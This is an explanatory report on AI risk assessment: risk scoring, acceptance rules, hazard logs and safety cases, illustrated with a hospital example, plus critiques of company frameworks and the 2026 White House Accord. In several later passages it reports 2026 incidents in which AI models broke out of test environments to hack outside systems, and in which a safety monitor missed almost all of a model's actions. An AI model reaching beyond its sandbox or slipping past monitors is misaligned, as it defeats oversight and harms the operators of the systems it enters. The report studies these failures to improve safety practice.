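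The estimates are much less reliable than the method. Nine human experts took part in the Delphi study, but it covered only one scenario. For the others, language models stood in for experts, and one person checked their answers for implausible values. In the scenario where both gave estimates, the language models largely agreed with the humans about probabilities, but they tended to predict smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers and were more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures will also become outdated quickly, because attackers adapt to new defences and AI models improve.

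Publishing uncertain numbers can still be useful. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may not notice that they disagree, but if one expects 30 attempts per attacker and the other expects 300, they know what to discuss. Numbers also let a developer estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Capability thresholds don't allow this, because they measure only what the model can do.

There is no agreed best method. The EU Code of Practice tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the term should mean.

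### Scoring with Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues' method, whose hazard taxonomy appeared earlier, is a compromise between a matrix and a full calculation. Assessors describe a chain of events from a feature of the AI system to a harm, then estimate each link separately. For deliberate misuse, a simple version is:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

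Test results can provide evidence for individual links. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors could use that figure as partial evidence for the second link, after considering how closely the tests resembled real misuse.

The assessors then choose a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Severity 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, severity 2 at 20 deaths and severity 6 at 500 million deaths. Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten, such as one in 100 to one in ten. The bands are deliberately wide to avoid implying false precision.

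Team members estimate risks independently, then compare their assumptions if the results differ widely. The final estimate is the highest one that survives this discussion. The summary also shows the highest risk level for each group of features, so that several minor risks can't dilute a serious one. Assessors record the evidence, its quality, their assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong.

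The score depends heavily on the time period, so assessors must state the period they used. Suppose, for simplicity, that every serious harm in the hospital is a death. The chance that a particular list causes a death is about one in 40,000, which is likelihood level 4 and gives a risk level of 1. The chance of at least one death in a year is about 84%, which is likelihood level 8 and gives a risk level of 4.

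This scale labels severity 1 "marginal but non-trivial", while OpenAI's Codex scale classes a single death as catastrophic. A hospital would find the Codex scale more useful, but a government comparing threats to whole countries needs a scale that distinguishes 20 deaths from 20 million.

The conversion table can still put risks in the wrong order. A 90% chance of 19 deaths gets a risk level of 4, while a 2% chance of 20 deaths gets a 5, although the first would kill about 40 times as many people on average. Keeping only the highest score would also give a system with 30 risks at level 4 the same overall score as a system with only one such risk. No likelihood level in the published scales covers probabilities between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.

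Wisakanto and colleagues describe their tool as an early version in initial user testing. Specialists who reviewed it liked how it breaks down complex scenarios, but this doesn't show that its scores are accurate. Its main advantage over an ordinary matrix is that a critic can see the reasoning behind each score and challenge a particular link.

### Three rules for accepting a risk

After estimating the risk, the hospital still has to decide whether 1.8 serious harms a year is acceptable. Three kinds of rule are common, and they can give different answers.

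The simplest way to decide which risks to accept is to set a fixed limit. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

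A fixed limit is clear and hard to change without anyone noticing, but it can be almost impossible to verify by testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that a plane met the aviation limit would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers rely on what they know about the parts and how they fail, but they mostly lack this knowledge for AI models. The EU Code of Practice also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, safeguards that stop working and later improvements in a model's abilities. A hospital that followed this principle would compare the top of its range, rather than 1.8, with its limit.

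The second rule is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An organisation keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. Some risks are intolerable however much it would cost to reduce them. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend ALARP for choosing among safeguards for models like Codex.

Suppose the hospital could highlight every dose that differs from its own records for £20,000 a year, and this would halve the pharmacists' miss rate to 5%. The highlighting would prevent about 0.9 serious harms a year, at roughly £22,000 each, so the hospital would have no good reason to refuse it. The hospital could then have a second pharmacist check every list. At five minutes a list and £40 an hour, this would cost about £243,000 a year. If the second pharmacist caught 90% of the remaining errors, each serious harm prevented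 would cost about £300,000. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that was disproportionate, and the managers who pay for the safeguard are not the patients who would benefit from it.

The third rule is based on marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the new system and the risk in some baseline. European transport regulation uses a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. Comparing against a baseline is useful because it accounts for the harm of doing nothing. If handwritten lists caused an average of three serious harms a year, rejecting an assistant that caused 1.8 would result in 1.2 more serious harms a year than adopting it.

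However, the result depends on the baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Critics call the danger of a shifting baseline the "boiling frog" problem. If each company accepts a model that is only slightly riskier than those already available, each decision looks harmless while total risk keeps growing.

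The same could happen in the hospital. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every year, and each version causes serious harm 15% more often than the last. A manager who compares each version only with its predecessor might approve all of them. After four replacements, serious harms would have risen from 1.8 to about 3.1 a year, and patients would have been safer with handwritten lists. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every version with the same baseline, such as the average for the ten years before it introduced the assistant.

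| Rule | How the hospital might apply it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | At most one serious harm in ten years | Reject: the estimate is 18 times the limit |
| ALARP | Add every safeguard whose cost isn't disproportionate | Not yet: add the highlighting first |
| Marginal risk | Fewer serious harms than the three a year from handwritten lists | Probably accept, but the range of 0.6 to 4.2 includes three |

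Adding the highlighting would cut the estimate to about 0.9, with a range of 0.3 to 2.1. Even the top of that range is below the old average, so the hospital could be more confident that the assistant passes the marginal test. The assistant would still not meet the fixed limit. The hospital could reasonably use it while looking for further safeguards, as long as it didn't describe the remaining risk as negligible.

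Accepting risks one at a time can also conceal the total. The risks of wrong doses, missing medicines and privacy breaches might each be acceptable but together be too high. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers' frameworks mostly deal with individual risks and rarely explain how to judge them together. Some standards allow an increase in one risk to be offset by a reduction in another. This is easier to justify when the same people gain and lose. If patients with failing kidneys made up a tenth of all patients but suffered half of the serious harms, each of them would face nine times the risk of any other patient, even if the average risk had fallen. Khlaaf and colleagues also considered how harm was distributed between groups, which a severity and likelihood rating can't show.

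### The hazard log

The hospital needs to record its decision in enough detail for someone else to check it later. The hazard log entry for wrong doses might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A finished list contains a wrong dose |
| Causes | The model changes a dose; the scanner misreads a letter; the hospital record is out of date |
| First estimate | 1.8 serious harms a year (0.6 to 4.2, from the error rate alone) |
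| Safeguard | The screen highlights doses that differ from the hospital record |
| Evidence that it works | Pharmacists missed 5% of the errors planted in practice drafts |
| Remaining risk | 0.9 serious harms a year (0.3 to 2.1) |
| Assumptions | 200 lists a day; the tested version of the model; 5% of missed errors cause serious harm |
| Known gap | The screen doesn't highlight an outdated dose that matches the record |
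| Decision | The medical director accepts the risk for six months while the team looks for further safeguards |
| Review | Before any change to the model or the screen, after any serious harm, and after six months at the latest |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist |

The assumptions and the review conditions matter as much as the estimate. If the hospital opened a new wing and began sending home 300 patients a day, the expected number of serious harms would rise by half, and a reader of the log could see why. The hospital should also keep the old versions of each entry, so that a later reviewer can find out whether somebody lowered a rating because of a new safeguard, a new test or a deadline.

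### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system as a whole is safe enough to use in a specific setting, whereas a hazard log only records individual hazards. Many safety-critical industries use safety cases, and a few AI companies have begun to write them for particular risks. Wisakanto and colleagues describe their own method as a way to assess how risky a system is, whereas a safety case has to show why it is safe.

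The part of the hospital's safety case that deals with wrong doses could have this structure:

- **Claim:** For adults going home from this hospital, wrong doses cause fewer serious harms with the assistant than they did with handwritten lists.
  - The assistant puts a wrong dose in no more than about 1.2% of drafts. *Evidence:* the test of 1,000 drafts.
  - Pharmacists miss about 5% of those errors. *Evidence:* the trial with planted errors.
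  - Handwritten lists caused about three serious harms a year. *Evidence:* ten years of incident reports.
  - Every draft gets a pharmacist's check. *Evidence:* the software refuses to print a draft without one.

Setting out the argument like this lets a critic challenge specific points. They could ask whether the 1,000 drafts included enough patients on fifteen medicines, whether the planted errors were as plausible as the assistant's own, and whether staff reported every injury from a handwritten list. If staff reported only some of those injuries, the old lists were more dangerous than the records suggest, and the case for the assistant is stronger.

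A safety case can be persuasive and still be wrong, because it covers only the hazards someone has identified. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit the most advanced AI. Engineers designed them for mature technology, and they are less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. The hospital is in a better position than the developer of a general-purpose model, because its system has one use, a known group of patients and a result the hospital can count. But its safety case applies only to the version of the system it tested.

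## The distance between published principles and hazard work

The hospital's safety case contains claims an outsider can check, such as how many wrong doses the pharmacists miss. Most published statements about AI safety are much more general, and the earliest were lists of values.

By 2019 companies, governments and research bodies had written dozens of lists of AI ethics principles. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 of them. No principle appeared in every document, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and avoiding harm in 60. Definitions of these principles and proposals for putting them into practice varied between documents. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and found fairness in all of them and safety or security in 81%.

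Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI with medicine, which has similar principles. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacked all four.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that a code of values changes little by itself. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave written dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider a professional code of ethics made no measurable difference to their answers. People may behave differently at work, but the result does not support the hope that reading principles is enough.

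### From "systems should be safe" to an entry in the log

Suppose the hospital adopts the principle that its AI systems should be safe. One danger on its checklist was a weekly dose becoming a daily one, which can kill a patient who takes methotrexate, a weekly drug for arthritis. The table shows the steps from the principle to that danger.

| Step | What the hospital writes | How a critic could challenge it |
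|---|---|---|
| Principle | The assistant should be safe | Hardly anyone would disagree |
| Loss | A patient dies or is injured | Loss of privacy matters too |
| Hazard | A finished list tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day | Other weekly drugs carry the same danger |
| Cause | The model misreads an abbreviation for "weekly" in a family doctor's letter | An error in the hospital record could have the same result |
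| Safeguard | The software blocks any list with daily methotrexate until the pharmacist has checked the dose | The pharmacist might dismiss the warning out of habit |
| Evidence | Testers planted the error in 300 practice drafts, and the software blocked them all | All 300 drafts spelled the drug's name correctly |

The evidence is fairly strong for drafts like the ones in the test. If the software missed more than 1% of such drafts, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts. A critic who doubts the result can repeat the test with the drug's name misspelled. Nobody can test the statement in the first row this way, and a company could publish it about any product without examining the product.

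Principles do help with the second row. A hospital that has promised to respect privacy and treat people fairly is more likely to list breaches of medical confidentiality and unequal care as losses. But the hazards and their causes depend on the particular system, so somebody has to study that system to find them.

### Grades for company frameworks

Company safety frameworks are more specific than ethics principles because they name dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do about them. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published scores for twelve of these frameworks, based on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

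The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify a capability level at which they would pause development, or look systematically for unknown risks. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so companies couldn't meet all the criteria just by learning from each other.

A score of 35% rates what a company had written rather than how safe it is, and it depends on SaferAI's choice of criteria. Those criteria partly reflect SaferAI's own view of good practice, since it has also published a risk management framework. The absence of a search for unknown risks is more informative than the total scores, because readers can check it in the documents.

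The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains. The industry as a whole still failed to deal with "existential" threats, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). A company can also come first with a mediocre grade, since the highest overall grade in the institute's December 2025 edition was a C+.

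One reviewer for the summer 2025 edition complained that companies usually didn't explain how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure. Hazard analysis would supply that explanation. Without it, a reader can see that a model scored 40% on a biology test but can't tell whether that score indicates danger.

Krishan also reports that the 2026 panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Asked about the strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used. He added that even such a use wouldn't violate the company's red lines, because a human kept the final decision.

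A hazard analyst would investigate the human decision by asking what the person could see, how much time they had, and what they assumed the software had already checked. The hospital had to ask the same questions about its pharmacist. A developer can't answer them unless it knows how a customer uses its model, and a high grade for its published framework doesn't show that it knows this.

### How companies say they find hazards

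Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (September 2025) reports that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned "workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting", but described no systematic method. ISO 31000, by contrast, tells organisations to identify risks systematically. When Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent, he found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch hadn't made explicit.

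A workshop can find many hazards, as the SWIFT group did in the London warfarin study. That group worked from a diagram of the clinics' procedures, so a later reader could see which steps it had considered. But a framework that mentions only "workshops" doesn't show whether anyone discussed the staff who run the tests, the customers' software or the connection between a test environment and the internet. Mylius argues that a company without a systematic method can't be highly confident that it has found every significant risk, however well it handles the ones it knows about.

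An Oxford-led review by Ziosi and colleagues, published in April 2026, concluded that safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established risk management, and that some may undermine it. For example, companies focus on a model's capabilities at the expense of the settings in which people use it.

The review sorts unsolved problems into three groups. In the first, scientists don't yet agree on what to do. In the second, AI practice conflicts with established risk management. In the third, people broadly agree on what to do but organisations haven't done it properly. The groups need different remedies. More research would help with the first, but the third mostly requires staff, money and pressure from regulators or customers.

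The failure to list foreseeable misuses seems to belong partly to the first group and partly to the last. Ziosi and colleagues say methods for anticipating misuse are immature because a model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the software around it. But a company can list the misuses its staff have already thought of without any new science.

Evidence that safeguards work is often weak too, even when a company can truthfully report having them in place. OpenAI lowered two of its Codex ratings without knowing how much each safeguard reduced the risk, and Anthropic's monitor flagged almost none of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident.

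### Safety cases that start from capabilities

Safety cases have to connect claims to evidence, but as used in AI they may not close the gap between published principles and hazard work. Feakins and colleagues argued in March 2026 that AI researchers had borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

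In the version they criticise, a developer finishes a model, tests it for dangerous capabilities, and argues that it is safe to release because it has none. In aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. They test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but that is one step among many, and an aircraft maker couldn't justify a design by test results alone.

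AI developers also make early decisions that affect safety. They can change a model's training to limit what it learns about chemical and biological weapons, and managers can decide whether to build a type of model that performs better but whose reasoning is hidden. A safety case that begins after training is too late to influence either decision. Feakins and colleagues therefore want the case to start with development and continue until the company retires the system.

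Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how some published cases are built. One case claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and puts test results directly beneath the claim, with no argument connecting the two. The developer would have to explain why the tests cover the relevant attacks, whether the testers tried as hard as a criminal would, and what would happen if a customer gave the model better tools. Another paper implies that arguments about an organisation's safety culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think these arguments may matter more as systems become more capable.

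Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the danger that a document will merely confirm a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how developers think, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development.

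Some of this criticism is harsh for a new field. Several of the cases are only sketches, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a few papers do discuss earlier stages. Developers also have a technical reason to rely on tests after training, because nobody can calculate from a model's training data everything it will be able to do, the way an engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear. This justifies testing the finished model, but not leaving out the decisions that developers do control. A case that rests on what a model can't do may also fail as soon as the next model can do it, which is how OpenAI's rating of the Codex weapons hazard went out of date.

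### The companies' side

Capability thresholds direct effort to the gravest harms. A company with 50 safety researchers can't study every use of its model, and time spent on minor errors leaves less for preventing the development of biological weapons. Mylius accepts this point, writing that a company that has already identified hazards of particular concern should concentrate on preventing them before attempting full coverage. This argument is sound for hazards already identified, but it can't justify a weak search for others. In the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, the security tests themselves became a source of hazard when models broke into outside systems during them.

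Companies can also say that capability tests are repeatable. They can run the same test on every model, while two groups of experts may list very different hazards, as the London pharmacists did. This is an advantage, but a repeatable score still needs interpretation. Suppose a company sets a threshold of 60% on a test of hacking ability. Its model repeatably scores 45% alone and 70% with software that lets it run code and correct its mistakes. To decide which score to compare with the threshold, the company has to ask how people will use the model.

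The evidence partly supports a third reply, that the older methods assume stable systems. Ziosi and colleagues point out that standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for systems with a narrow purpose. Failure rates can also change whenever a developer replaces a model. But a model works alongside filters, monitors, identity checks and staff, and engineers can analyse these without knowing what happens inside the model. Mylius suggests that analysts could reuse much of an STPA from one product to the next and revise the parts that have changed.

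The cost may also be lower than companies fear. Mylius describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if known earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. This suggests that a large company could afford to try the method on a frontier model. It doesn't show how many hazards the method would find there, because the study looked at service reliability and the incidents were judged preventable in hindsight.

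The hardest reply to check is that companies do hazard work they don't publish. They have good reason to keep some of it secret, because a detailed account of how a model could help attackers might itself help them. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must give regulators their full frameworks but may publish only summaries. OpenAI's Codex analysis shows that at least one company has rated hazards individually. A company may therefore have a method even if its public documents don't describe one.

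However, events in 2026 give little reason to assume that unpublished work fills the gap. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, somebody at OpenAI had seen a danger, and the failure was in how executives responded. Outsiders can't settle such questions by reading frameworks and need access to the company's records.

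### The White House Accord

External auditors might get that access under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
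2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the repairs.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

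The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some after meeting the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The commitments below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
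|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards; try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are also scheduled to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have to begin without an agreed standard to check against.

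None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a hazard analysis. The accord names a few kinds of risk, then moves to checking safeguards. An auditor could confirm that every safeguard works without asking whether one is missing. In the hospital, the auditor might verify that a pharmacist approves every list but never learn that some approvals happen before the allergy record has loaded.

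The Straits Times describes the auditors' task differently, as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That assessment would miss any hazard that is part of the design, such as the one-page limit, which worked as the managers intended but removed inhalers from medication lists.

Independent checks could still be valuable because many published frameworks lack evidence that their safeguards work. An auditor who had tested Anthropic's monitor on a model with mistaken beliefs about its surroundings might have found the weakness before an incident revealed it. The minimum standards could also go further than the accord and require a hazard analysis. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

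### Questions for judging a framework

Readers can learn a lot about a framework by asking what it would require people to do. The table applies seven questions to the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Question | Answer for OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
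| How does the company look for hazards? | A "holistic" assessment that draws on internal research and outside advice; no named technique |
| Can a reader follow a hazard from its cause to the harm? | Partly: it describes some routes, such as a novice making a known biological weapon with a model's help |
| Does it consider the setting in which people use the model? | To some extent: a major change, such as publishing the model's weights, can require a new review |
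| What evidence does a safeguard need? | An internal report on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough; no maximum failure rate |
| Who can refuse a release? | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can overrule them |
| When can the company relax its rules? | When a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include saying so publicly |

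OpenAI's framework is clear about the severity of harm and about who decides. A reader would need this information after something had gone wrong, to check whether the company had kept its word. The framework is much less clear about how hazards are found. The previous version, from 2023, also tracked the ability to persuade people, but the 2025 version leaves that risk to other company policies, and readers can't repeat the assessment that led to the change.

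OpenAI says that before relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But several companies with similar rules could each relax their safeguards in response to the others, which is the "boiling frog" problem again.

Past incidents can be used to check whether a framework would have led anyone to look for their causes. In 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. OpenAI's framework tracks cybersecurity, so it would have led staff to measure how well a model could hack, but it names no method that would have led them to ask whether the test environment was sealed.
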